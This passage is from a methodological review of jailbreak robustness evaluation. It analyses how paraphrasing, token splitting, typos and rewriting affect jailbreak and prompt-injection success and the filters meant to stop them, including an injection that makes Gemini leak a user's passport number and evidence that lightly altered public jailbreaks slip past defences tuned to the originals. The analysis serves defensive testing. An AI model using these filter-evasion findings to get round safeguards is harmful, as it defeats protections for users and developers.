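Measuring $\theta$ and $b$ gives the product on the right but not its two factors. For Guanaco, $\theta$ is 0.33 and $b$ is about 0.31, so $k(s-0.31)=0.02$. Very different values of $k$ and $s$ satisfy this equation.

| Share of paraphrases that keep the attack content ($k$) | Success rate of those paraphrases ($s$) |
|---|---|
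| 3% | 96% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 33% |

In the first row, the paraphraser drops the gibberish suffix 97% of the time, and the few paraphrases that keep it work as well as the original. In the last row, every paraphrase keeps the content in some form, but rewording removes nearly all of its effect. Only the last row would be good evidence that attacks near the original fail, because in the first row hardly any nearby attacks were tested and the low success rate mostly reflects how often the paraphraser drops the suffix.

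Liu and colleagues saw the paraphraser discard most suffixes, so the upper rows are more plausible, but it may keep part of some suffixes. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) claims that meaning-preserving rewrites help explain how GCG's strings work, which suggests that a rewriter can sometimes put part of a string into words. An attacker can also try to raise $k$. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as a paraphraser and found an input that made it return a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They had full access to the model's parameters and expect the attack to be harder without that access.

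In a separate experiment in the same paper, Jain and colleagues changed how the prompt was tokenised instead of paraphrasing it. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging smaller pieces of text, and they skipped a random 40% of those merges. The model therefore received every character of the prompt, including the suffix, but split into different tokens. The table gives the average of four runs.

| Target model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, split tokens | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, split tokens |
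|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |

On Vicuna, the suffix raised the success rate by 73 points with normal tokens and by 41 points with split tokens. On Guanaco, the increase fell from 64 points to 19. Many of these altered versions still worked, which could not be inferred from the 5% and 33% success rates measured after paraphrasing.

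Splitting tokens also made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply with the plain request, so a tester has to estimate $b$ from the plain request altered in the same way. The no-attack column in the paraphrasing test is only a substitute, because it reports results for the request in its original wording.

The equation is more informative for AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues don't give a no-attack rate with the comparison, but the 6% for paraphrased GCG prompts is a reasonable estimate of $b$, since the paraphraser usually reduced those prompts to the plain request. That gives $k(s-0.06)=0.62$. Because $s$ cannot exceed 1, at least 66% of the paraphrases kept the attack content. Because $k$ cannot exceed 1, the paraphrases that kept it worked at least 68% of the time.

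Within those limits, the paraphraser may have lost the jailbreak in about a third of cases and left the rest as effective as before, or it may have kept the jailbreak every time in a wording that worked less often. The observation that the prompts kept their meaning favours the second explanation, but the paper gives no count of how many did.

For persuasive prompts, Zeng and colleagues came close to measuring $b$ directly. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to summarise each persuasive prompt as the plain request behind it, then sent the summary to the target. The ASR fell to 2% on Llama 2, 4% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on GPT-4. The 34% to 60% that remained after ordinary paraphrasing must therefore have come almost entirely from prompts that kept some of the persuasion. Asking GPT-4 for the core question, without fine-tuning, gave rates of 22%, 42% and 46%, perhaps because those summaries often kept part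 of the argument.

### Paraphrasers that refuse or change the request

So far the calculation assumes that every paraphrase at least contains the harmful request. But the paraphraser is usually a safety-trained model too, and it may refuse the task or tone the request down. If this happens with probability $r$ and never produces a success, the formula becomes

$$\theta = k\,s + (1-k-r)\,b.$$

The Alpaca results give a rough estimate of $r$. Alpaca complied with 95% of the plain requests and 96% of those with a suffix, so dropping the suffix should have made almost no difference. But the rate fell to 88% after paraphrasing, which Jain and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful prompt. Dividing 88% by 95% suggests that about 7% of the paraphrases no longer contained a usable request. If the same was true on Guanaco, about 7% of the paraphrases would have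 kept a fully effective suffix, rather than 3%.

A paraphraser can fail in less obvious ways, such as answering the prompt or changing its intent. Jain and colleagues found that ChatGPT occasionally answered a harmless instruction it was supposed to paraphrase. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reword a request about self-harm persuasively, it wrote a request for healthier ways to cope. The problem was serious enough that they trained their own rewriting model.

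The paraphraser's effect is harder to isolate in tests by Google DeepMind. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or calendar event. The attacker wants Gemini to send them the user's passport number. This aim differs from a jailbreak's, and success is easier to judge because Gemini must make a specific function call containing the correct private data.

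Of the three automated searches used, Beam Search produces instructions that end in a string of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce natural language. As a defence, another model paraphrased the retrieved text before it reached Gemini. Each rate in the table is for the most successful attack text that a search found, tested on 500 conversations.

| Search method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, before → after | Gemini 1.5 Pro, before → after | Gemini 2.0 Flash, before → after |
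|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 84.4% → 0% | 99.4% → 0.8% | 98.6% → 17.6% |
| Actor Critic | 97.6% → 1% | 98.2% → 0% | 96.8% → 53.0% |
| TAP | 82.4% → 40% | 87.8% → 36.4% | 100% → 77.4% |

According to the paper, paraphrasing brought success in the Gemini 1.5 tests "close to zero across all attacks", but TAP still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. More surprisingly, Actor Critic's fluent texts almost stopped working on both Gemini 1.5 models but kept more than half of their success on Gemini 2.0. On Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model, the fluent attack did worse after paraphrasing than the one with random tokens. Actor Critic's success rate fell from 76% to 3% and Beam Search's from 96% to 17%.

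One possible reason is that the paraphraser refused. Shi and colleagues point out that a paraphraser may recognise a malicious instruction and reply with a refusal, so the attack never reaches the target. The success rate would then be near zero regardless of how Gemini would have responded to a faithful paraphrase. Another possibility is that paraphrasing altered details the attack needed, such as the exact function call in the published example of an Actor Critic attack. The success rates alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. The Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 tests also used different scenarios, with the instruction in an email in one and a calendar event in the other.

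These are also peak rates, each from the best of fewer than 20 attack texts, so the average text did no better and may have done much worse. When Shi and colleagues reran the searches on Gemini 2.0 with the paraphraser in place, TAP found a text that succeeded 95.2% of the time after paraphrasing. The best results from Actor Critic and Beam Search were lower than before, at 31.2% and 4.8%. A search can evidently select fluent attacks that a particular paraphraser barely affects, so attacks found this way are not typical of fluent attacks.

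### Scoring the paraphrases

A tester can resolve most of these ambiguities by saving the paraphrases and extending the same-request check to the attack content. Before the target responds, a scorer sorts the paraphrases into three groups: those that keep both the harmful request and the attack content, those that keep only the request, and those that lose the request through a refusal, an answer or a change of subject. The fractions of paraphrases in these groups estimate $k$, $1-k-r$ and $r$, and the success rates in the first two estimate $s$ and $b$. The tester should report the success rate in the first group alongside the rate over all paraphrases.

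The scorer must not see the target's response, because a scorer who knows that a paraphrase failed may conclude from this that it lost the attack content, which would push $s$ upwards. The criteria also need to suit the attack. For a fluent jailbreak, the scorer can check whether the scenario, assigned role or stated justification is still there. If a paraphrase copies an unreadable suffix exactly, it varies only the wording of the request and can't show whether other strings near the suffix would work.

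Human checking is feasible for a few hundred prompts. Zeng and colleagues had three annotators check 240 of their persuasive prompts, and 223 (92.9%) used the assigned technique correctly. The annotation form also asked whether the prompt kept its original harmful intent. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) relies on instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to preserve the intent of each attack while writing five variants of it, but this does not confirm that the variants kept the intent. The study fixed its variants before measuring anything, which prevents the tester from choosing paraphrases that give a desired result.

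If the paraphraser usually drops the attack, scoring alone won't be enough. With $k$ at 3%, a sample of 300 paraphrases would contain about nine that kept the content, and the standard error of their success rate could be as large as 17 percentage points. Collecting 100 that did would take more than 3,000 paraphrases. For suffixes, it is more practical to change the string's characters directly or to split it into different tokens.

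### How much of a fluent attack survives

The early tests support the claim that fluent attacks survive paraphrasing more often than optimised suffixes, with the AutoDAN comparison as the strongest evidence. Paraphrasing still weakened the fluent attacks. AutoDAN lost 29 points and the persuasive prompts lost 32 to 58.

Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues avoids several of the problems with those tests. They took 77 handwritten jailbreak templates and had ChatGPT write three rephrasings of each. They then combined every template with the same 50 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to two Claude models from 2023. ChatGPT rephrased only the templates, so it could not refuse or soften the requests. The comparison also includes the templates that rarely worked, so it isn't distorted by choosing prompts that had just succeeded.

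| Target model | Original templates, successes / attempts | Rephrased templates, successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1 | 16 / 3,850 (0.42%) | 44 / 11,550 (0.38%) |
| Claude 2 | 376 / 3,850 (9.8%) | 420 / 11,550 (3.6%) |

On Claude 2, rephrasing cut the success rate by almost two thirds. On Claude Instant 1 it made no clear difference, but the original templates succeeded so few times that the test could have missed a large change. Attempts with the same template are also correlated, so the samples are less informative than their size suggests. The experiment still shows that rewording can weaken fluent jailbreaks considerably when the harmful request stays the same. It does not show whether ChatGPT removed important parts of the templates or only expressed them less effectively.

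Rewording also reduced success in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which tested a defence that compares incoming prompts with known jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini substituted synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them less similar to the known ones. Against the defended model, 1.4% of the reworded prompts succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The paper suggests that the substitutions may have removed some of the cues that made the jailbreaks work. The result could differ for paraphrases written to preserve the attack, since these were written to reduce similarity.

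## Rewording jailbreaks that the developer already knows

Most of the attacks in the paraphrasing tests were new to the target's developer. But a developer can collect jailbreaks from public websites as easily as an attacker can, then train the model to refuse them or install a filter that blocks them. After that, resending one of these prompts mainly measures how well the developer dealt with that particular text.

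### Public jailbreaks and a later GPT-3.5

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They grouped the prompts by textual similarity and chose 55 from the 11 largest groups. They had GPT-4 write 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They then sent each model every question five times with every jailbreak, giving 107,250 responses per model. The ASR here is the share of responses that answer the question, excluding those that only describe the topic.

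Later versions of the paper compare three releases of GPT-3.5 from 2023.

| GPT-3.5 release | Plain question | Average over the 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The rate for plain questions is high because many concern political campaigning or legal and financial advice, and the model often answered these. The March release answered only 5% of plain questions about illegal activity. The rate for plain questions barely changed over the year, but by November the average jailbreak succeeded only a quarter as often as asking plainly. Shen and colleagues also placed harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, inside jailbreaks that had stopped working. The November release refused those too, so it must have been reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question.

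They then altered the jailbreaks and tried them on the November release. One method introduced random typing errors into 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. Another translated the prompt from English into Chinese and back. The other two used the June release of GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the prompt, each with a different instruction. The columns headed "attempts" give the average number of altered versions needed to exceed the original ASR.

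| Alteration | Average jailbreak, ASR | Attempts | Most effective jailbreak, ASR | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | – | 47.7% | – |
| Typos in 1% of words | 26.9% | 9.1 | 51.7% | 2.7 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% | 1.7 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 27.9% | 9.6 | 85.7% | 3.0 |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 8.8 | 60.0% | 3.3 |
| Model paraphrase, first instruction | 37.6% | 8.4 | 68.7% | 3.3 |
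| Model paraphrase, second instruction | 35.9% | 8.8 | 71.4% | 1.6 |

Every alteration raised the ASR. Random damage to a prompt normally makes an attack weaker, so the rise needs an explanation.

### Why the original can be the weakest version

Suppose a developer adds a defence that blocks variant $v$ with probability $h(v)$, and that $v$ would succeed with probability $s(v)$ if nothing blocked it. Its success probability is then

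$$p(v) = [1-h(v)]\,s(v).$$

Before the fix, $h$ is zero everywhere, and the original is likely to be among the strongest versions because people share prompts that work. A fix built around the original text makes $h$ largest there. If $h$ falls faster than $s$ as the wording changes, the most successful prompts after the fix will be some distance from the original. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

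| Version | Success before the fix, $s$ | Blocked by the fix, $h$ | Success after the fix, $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Light rewording | 85% | 50% | 42.5% |
| Heavy rewording | 30% | 10% | 27% |

A tester who only resends the original would conclude that the fix had cut the success rate by a factor of twenty, but it only halved the rate for light rewordings. More resends wouldn't reveal this. If the original fails 300 times in a row, the rule of three puts its success rate below 1%, but that limit applies only to the exact string tested, not to its variants.

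Selecting a prompt because it succeeded once creates the opposite bias, making a found attack look stronger than it is. To test a fix properly, the developer has to draw the variants before the fix exists, keep them out of the material used for training or filtering, and measure the variant success rate on the model before and after the fix. A developer who adds some of the variants to the filter needs new ones for the next test.

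Shen and colleagues found that average success peaked at 5% typos and fell at 10%, which matches the invented example. For the most effective jailbreak, success was still rising at 10%.

### What else could produce the rise

Shen and colleagues offer the safeguard as a hypothesis. The refusals of harmless questions are good evidence that the November release responded to something in the jailbreaks, but it could have been the exact text, a few typical phrases or the general style of a role-play prompt. OpenAI could have added the safeguard as a separate filter or by retraining the model. Only the altered prompts can show how narrow the defence was, and their results are harder to interpret than they appear in the table.

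The "attempts" columns give the number of versions it took to beat the original jailbreak, not an average over all variants. If each new version had the same chance of beating the original, an average of nine attempts would put that chance at about one in nine, so most altered versions of a typical jailbreak would have done no better than the original. For the most effective jailbreaks, the same calculation gives a chance of 30% to 62%.

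Retrying could also have raised the ASRs directly. The results section doesn't state whether a question counted as answered when any of several altered prompts worked. If it did, three independent tries at the original 47.7% rate would give $1-0.523^3$, or 85.7%, the same figure reported for 10% typos, which took 3.0 attempts on average. The match is probably a coincidence, because the same formula gives 83% for 1% typos, while the reported rate is 51.7%. But the calculation shows that retrying alone could produce an increase of this size.

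Alteration may instead have raised the ASR by removing or damaging the attack text, since plain questions had an ASR of 41.6% and the altered jailbreaks' average ASRs were all lower, from 26.9% to 38.8%. A paraphraser that drops the attack content, as some did with optimised suffixes, would move the ASR from 10.3% towards 41.6% without any jailbreak taking place. Typing errors can't remove much content, but they may spoil the phrases that trigger a refusal and leave the question answerable. Only the most effective jailbreaks exceeded the plain rate after alteration, so only they support the claim that an attack survived. But the column reports whichever jailbreak did best in each condition, so the top prompt under 10% typos may not be the one that scored 47.7% unaltered.

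Altered prompts may also have led to more judging errors. Gao (2026) points out in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that automated judges assign the attack success rate in almost every jailbreak paper.

These objections don't change the finding that the unaltered text had become worse than useless on the November release. How often a randomly chosen variant escaped the defence is much less certain. Measuring that would require testing a fixed set of variants of each jailbreak on both the June and November releases and counting every result.

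The safeguard also didn't cover every public jailbreak. Shen and colleagues tested another 129 prompts from smaller groups. The average ASR of these prompts fell from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November, but three still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

### A filter that matches words

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* removes the doubt about retries by fixing its paraphrases in advance. The study tests defences that companies place around a language model, using attack categories from OWASP, a software-security organisation. One defence is a filter that returns a standard refusal whenever a prompt matches any of eight text patterns. The test set has 60 attack templates with five paraphrases each, and the outcome is the share of prompts that the defence blocks. This measures $h$, not attack success, because most of the targets are small programs that imitate a chatbot.

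| Attack type | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked | Fisher exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | p = 0.04 |
| Extracting the system prompt | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | p = 0.02 |
| All 60 templates | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) | p = 0.004 |

The filter missed 80% of the jailbreaks even in their original wording, and paraphrasing let most of the others through. This is the narrow kind of defence, in which $h$ falls quickly with distance. Part of the drop comes from the experimental design, however, because the paraphraser was told to avoid the original's trigger words, which this type of filter depends on. A user who happens to phrase things differently would keep some of those words, so the results describe an opponent who is trying to avoid detection.

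The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The test treats the 100 jailbreak paraphrases as independent, although they come from 20 templates. A manual check covered only 15 of the 300 paraphrases, so an unknown number may no longer contain an attack. The paper argues that the result would hold unless about 70% no longer did. But if half the jailbreak paraphrases had become harmless and all five blocked ones were still attacks, the fair comparison would be 4 of 20 against 5 of 50, which gives a p-value of 0.26.

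The study reports that paraphrasing doesn't weaken a different defence, which limits the length, rate and cost of requests. A rate limit shouldn't depend on how requests are worded, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate this. Once the tester sent prompts slowly enough to stay below the rate limit, the defence blocked 0% of both the originals and the paraphrases, so paraphrasing couldn't have lowered the block rate.

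Placing the same filter in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced block rates identical to those of the filter alone. The paper concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. But it counts a prompt as blocked only if the response is the standard refusal phrase or one of two error codes, which may explain the result. If Gemini refused a request using different wording, the prompt would still count as unblocked.

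### A filter that matches meaning

In the test of *GuardrailAgent*, by contrast, rewording lowered the success rate. The difference in design helps explain why. GuardrailAgent stores about 2,400 known jailbreaks and compares each incoming prompt with the three most similar in meaning. If a prompt passes this lookup, a language model checks it for attack strategies summarised from 30 research papers. GuardrailAgent also checks the target's response.

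GPT-4o-mini replaced words in the prompt with synonyms to evade the lookup. It stopped when the prompt's similarity to the stored jailbreaks fell below the threshold, or after 20 rounds.

| Stage | Reworded prompts (of 1,440) | Original prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the lookup | 232 (16.1%) | not given |
| Passed all checks on the prompt | 48 (3.3%) | 6.9% |
| Succeeded | 20 (1.4%) | 4.9% |

After 20 rounds of substitution, the lookup still caught 84% of the prompts. The strategy check caught four out of five of the prompts that the lookup missed.

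A filter based on meaning is harder to evade without damaging the attack. Suppose a jailbreak relies on a detailed fictional role. Typing errors leave the role intact and may defeat a filter that searches for particular words. To lower a similarity score based on meaning, the rewriter has to make the role vaguer or replace it, and the target may then stop playing it. In the formula, $h$ and $s$ then depend on the same features of the prompt and fall together, so there may be no distance at which a variant escapes the filter and still works.

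The counts partly support such a loss of effectiveness. Among prompts that passed all the checks on the prompt, 42% of the reworded ones succeeded (20 of 48), compared with about 71% of the originals (4.9% divided by 6.9%). If rewording had only made detection easier, those shares should be similar. They aren't directly comparable, since different prompts passed in each case, and with 48 prompts the 42% has a standard error of 7 points. The rest of the decline came from the checks rather than the target model, as the share of prompts that passed them fell from 6.9% to 3.3%. Sending the same reworded prompts to the undefended model would have measured the loss of effectiveness directly.

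An attacker could also do better than 1.4% by keeping the originals that already work and rewording only the rest. This would succeed on at least 4.9% of prompts, and on 6.3% if none of the 20 reworded successes came from originals that already worked.

GuardrailAgent's results on other attacks suggest that storing known attacks can protect against rewordings with the same content but can miss versions that pursue the same goal in a different way. In a test that began with an empty store, adding a few of AutoDAN's prompts was enough to detect nearly all the others, because they repeat one instruction in different sentences. Detection stayed much weaker for TAP and a similar method called PAIR, in which an attacker model revises the whole prompt after each failure.

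### Harmless paraphrases as a control

A defence can stop reworded attacks by reacting to the rewording rather than the attack. If it blocks 80% of paraphrased jailbreaks but also 70% of harmless prompts paraphrased in the same way, little of its apparent success comes from recognising attacks. Each test of variants therefore needs harmless prompts altered in the same way. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, including a request for a one-day Rome itinerary that resembled a stored travel prompt, but those prompts were not paraphrases.

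Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026), supplies this control for five widely used detectors. The null hypothesis is that a prompt is harmless, and a false alarm is a Type I error, a rejection of a true null hypothesis. The method relies on *exchangeability*. As *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines it, a set of random quantities is exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

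$$(Z_{\pi(1)},\dots,Z_{\pi(n+1)}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_1,\dots,Z_{n+1}) \quad\text{for every permutation } \pi.$$

Applied to a harmless prompt and $n$ paraphrases of it, the assumption means that nothing systematic marks out the original. Its detector score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. If $S_0$ is the original's score and $S_1,\dots,S_n$ are those of the paraphrases, a standard permutation test uses

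$$P = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_0\}}{n+1}.$$

With 19 paraphrases, the original has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, barring ties. Raising an alarm only when it does gives any detector a 5% false-alarm rate, however badly calibrated its scores are.

The assumption can easily fail because people write the original prompts, while a language model usually writes the paraphrases, which may be longer, tidier or more formal. If the detector responds to those differences, the original's rank is no longer random. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring* proves, for a related problem, that paraphrasing every item independently by the same rule preserves exchangeability between items, but that scores which also use the original input need a further assumption. It is therefore safest to compare paraphrases with other paraphrases.

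Punjabi tested the detectors on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two benchmarks. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. If the prompts were exchangeable, the p-values would be uniformly distributed for any detector. Instead, the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a uniform one was 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the detector. Except for any part caused by tied scores, this gap is evidence that the detectors treated originals and paraphrases differently.

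Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. False alarms on harmless content fell to between 11% and 23%. The lowest default rate was 5%, so if both ranges cover the same prompts, at least one detector got worse. Detection on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, also fell sharply, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five detectors caught only 10% to 14% of the attacks, about as many as the false-alarm rates would produce by chance. The fifth, Meta's Llama Guard 4, caught 42%. High detection rates at the default thresholds thus depended heavily on flagging harmless text as well.

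An average false-alarm rate can also hide that a model refuses some wordings of a harmless request and answers others. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) introduces 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters that share an intent but differ in wording, so a tester can check whether a new defence causes this inconsistency. Evaluations of jailbreak defences usually report attack success and loss of usefulness, and neither would reveal it.

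The harmless prompts must also be new to the defence. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines a guardrail that flags an AI agent's replies by their similarity to other text. Its threshold produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration cases for either model, Luna or Sol. On harmless cases with different request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of 192 of Sol's (35.9%). Naively applying the rule of three to the calibration results would have put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 1.6%, but the rule covers only fresh draws from the same distribution, and the calibration cases had already been used to choose the threshold. Compared with a looser threshold, this one also cut the number of real problems detected in Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to one.

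## Character noise and rewriting applied to semantic jailbreaks

In the early tests, paraphrasing cut the success of fluent attacks by a third to two thirds. Pratap and colleagues found no such loss on average when they altered jailbreaks already circulating in public. They were auditing six defences that alter or screen a prompt before the model answers it. Three of the defences make several random variants of each prompt, so the audit also measures how well semantic jailbreaks survive alteration.

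### An audit of public jailbreaks

The 100 prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord, GitHub and research papers, along with some that the researchers wrote. They average about 400 tokens. One published example surrounds its request with a survival story, a cast of expert characters and an instruction to leave out warnings.

Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak as one that is fluent and doesn't depend on a short stretch of text that could be removed. The results support the first part, because a detector of improbable text flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. The evidence for the second part is weaker and comes from Erase-and-Check, a defence that deletes text from the end of a prompt and has a filter examine what remains. The ASR over conversations was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The deletions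 evidently didn't help the filter, but this doesn't show that the target would have complied with the shortened prompts.

The targets were six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Of the audit's 13,800 records, 600 are single responses to unaltered prompts and 2,400 come from the three defences that make variants:

- SmoothLLM, the defence by Robey and colleagues, replaced a random 10% of the characters in each of ten copies.
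- Self-Denoised Smoothing hid 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and had the target model fill the gaps.
- Semantic Smoothing rewrote the prompt seven times while trying to preserve its meaning.

In each case the target answered every copy, and a majority vote decided whether the attack had succeeded. The judge was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

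| Model | Unaltered | Character changes | Masking and reconstruction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 10.66% | 16.00% |

The mean ASR was 2.67 points higher with rewriting, at 16.00% (192 of 1,200 conversations) compared with 13.33% (80 of 600) without it. If the conversations were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. The 95% interval for the change runs from −3 to +19 points on Phi-4 and from −5 to +18 on Granite. These results rule out a halving of the ASR on either model, but they don't establish an increase.

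The rise on Phi-4 under character changes has a p-value of about 0.03. Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one result at this level would not be surprising by chance. They suggest that the noise damages the surface wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse but leaves the meaning intact. If so, more noise should raise the ASR further, but they tested only the 10% level.

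Masking halved the ASR on Granite, a change too large to attribute to chance even after 30 comparisons. Pratap and colleagues argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing 30%, so a model asked to fill the gaps rebuilds the attack. This explanation fits Phi-4 better than Granite, where they suggest masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to matter. Of the 600 masking runs, 43 ended in technical errors.

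Small changes in ASR on the other four models are weak evidence of an effect. The detector of improbable text doesn't alter prompts, so it could block jailbreaks but not create them. Yet Gemma's ASR still rose from 0% at baseline to 5% in that part of the audit. Variation between runs could therefore explain DeepSeek's 4% and 1.5%.

### How a majority vote changes the rate

The baseline counts one response per prompt, while the altered conditions count a vote over seven or ten responses. A vote exaggerates whichever outcome is more common. The table shows the effect when each copy succeeds independently with the same probability and a tie counts as a refusal, as in SmoothLLM's definition.

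| Success rate of each copy | Majority of seven succeeds | Majority of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 6% | 2% |
| 40% | 29% | 17% |
| 56% | 63% | 53% |
| 80% | 97% | 97% |

If every prompt had a 56% chance of success on Granite, voting alone would produce success rates of 63% for rewriting and 53% for character changes. The measured rates were 62.5% and 49%, so voting can explain Granite's results without any effect from altering the prompts. If every prompt had a 24% chance on Phi-4, voting alone would produce rates of 6% and 2%, far below the measured 32% and 38%. Phi-4's successes must therefore be concentrated in prompts whose variants usually work.

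The voting results also limit how often individual rewrites could have succeeded. Voting over seven independent copies can multiply a prompt's success rate by at most about 1.25, and the same limit applies to its failure rate. Ignoring sampling error, between 26% and 46% of individual rewrites must have succeeded on Phi-4, and between 50% and 70% on Granite. The unaltered prompts succeeded 24% of the time on Phi-4 and 56% on Granite, so rewriting probably reduced the attacks' success rate little or not at all.

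### All-or-nothing outcomes within a prompt

Pratap and colleagues predicted this concentration before looking at the results. If the attack lies in the prompt's meaning, every faithful rewrite should preserve it, so the copies of one prompt should all succeed or all fail. They report that the votes after rewriting were bimodal but don't give the counts.

They do give counts for Erase-and-Check. Of its 1,800 records, 84.28% had every shortened version labelled safe, and the other 15.72% had every version labelled unsafe. These labels can't simply record whether the target complied, because only 91 of the about 237 jailbreaks (an ASR of 13.16%) were in the all-unsafe records. The other 146 or so must have come from all-safe records. The split may describe the filter's verdicts, so it is weak evidence about how the target would respond to variants.

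Seven copies are also too few to distinguish a prompt that always works from one that usually does. The 95% interval for the prompt's variant success rate is 59% to 100% if all seven succeed, and 0% to 41% if all seven fail.

To the extent that outcomes are all-or-nothing, extra variants add little information about the average over prompts. The variance formula for variants and responses applies here with prompts in place of variants and variants in place of responses. Suppose a tester makes $V$ variants of each of $P$ prompts and collects one response to each. The correlation between two variants of the same prompt is $\rho = \sigma_B^2/(\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2)$, and the $PV$ responses are worth only

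$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{PV}{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For example, 100 prompts with seven rewrites each give 700 responses. The table assumes an average success rate of 32%.

| Correlation within a prompt, $\rho$ | Equivalent independent responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 438 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 175 | 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | 109 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7 points |

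At a correlation of 0.9, making 70 rewrites of each prompt instead of seven would raise the equivalent number of independent prompts only from 109 to 111. The tester would gain far more by collecting new prompts. Many variants of one prompt are still useful for studying that prompt alone.

### Earlier tests in which fluent attacks weakened

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on the fluent prompts that PAIR's attacker model writes. They report that it halved PAIR's ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4 and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Their comparison with other defences used ten copies and changed 5% of the characters, and it shows a much smaller effect on GPT-3.5.

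| Target model | PAIR, no defence | Character changes and vote | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 4% |

A fall from 76% to 12% is a reduction by a factor of about six. The factor of 29 comes from a chart in which Robey and colleagues plotted the best result from a range of settings. They list 30 combinations of copy number and noise level for the tests behind their charts. Picking the lowest of many noisy rates makes a defence look stronger than it is, and it inflates the ratio most when the defended rate is close to zero.

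The last column gives another reason to discount the GPT-3.5 result. A perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text without altering prompts, stopped about four fifths of the PAIR attacks on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in the benchmark, so the blocked attacks were apparently oddly written and may not have been semantic jailbreaks by the audit's definition. The filter stopped few attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4, so the halving there is better evidence that character noise can weaken fluent prompts.

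Copies of the same PAIR prompt may also have mostly succeeded or failed together. When Robey and colleagues counted a jailbreak only if all ten copies succeeded, the ASR on Vicuna was 43%, only slightly below the 47% under majority voting. If each copy had an independent 80% chance of success, a majority would succeed 97% of the time, but all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. However, this version of the defence answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote isn't unanimous, and those answers could have raised the 43%.

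In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured how attack success varies with the number of altered characters. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, their fitted curve falls from 30.5% with no changes to 4.4% after six, then levels off near 1.3%. They report that it takes more changes to reduce PAIR to the same success rate.

### Seven ways of rewriting a prompt

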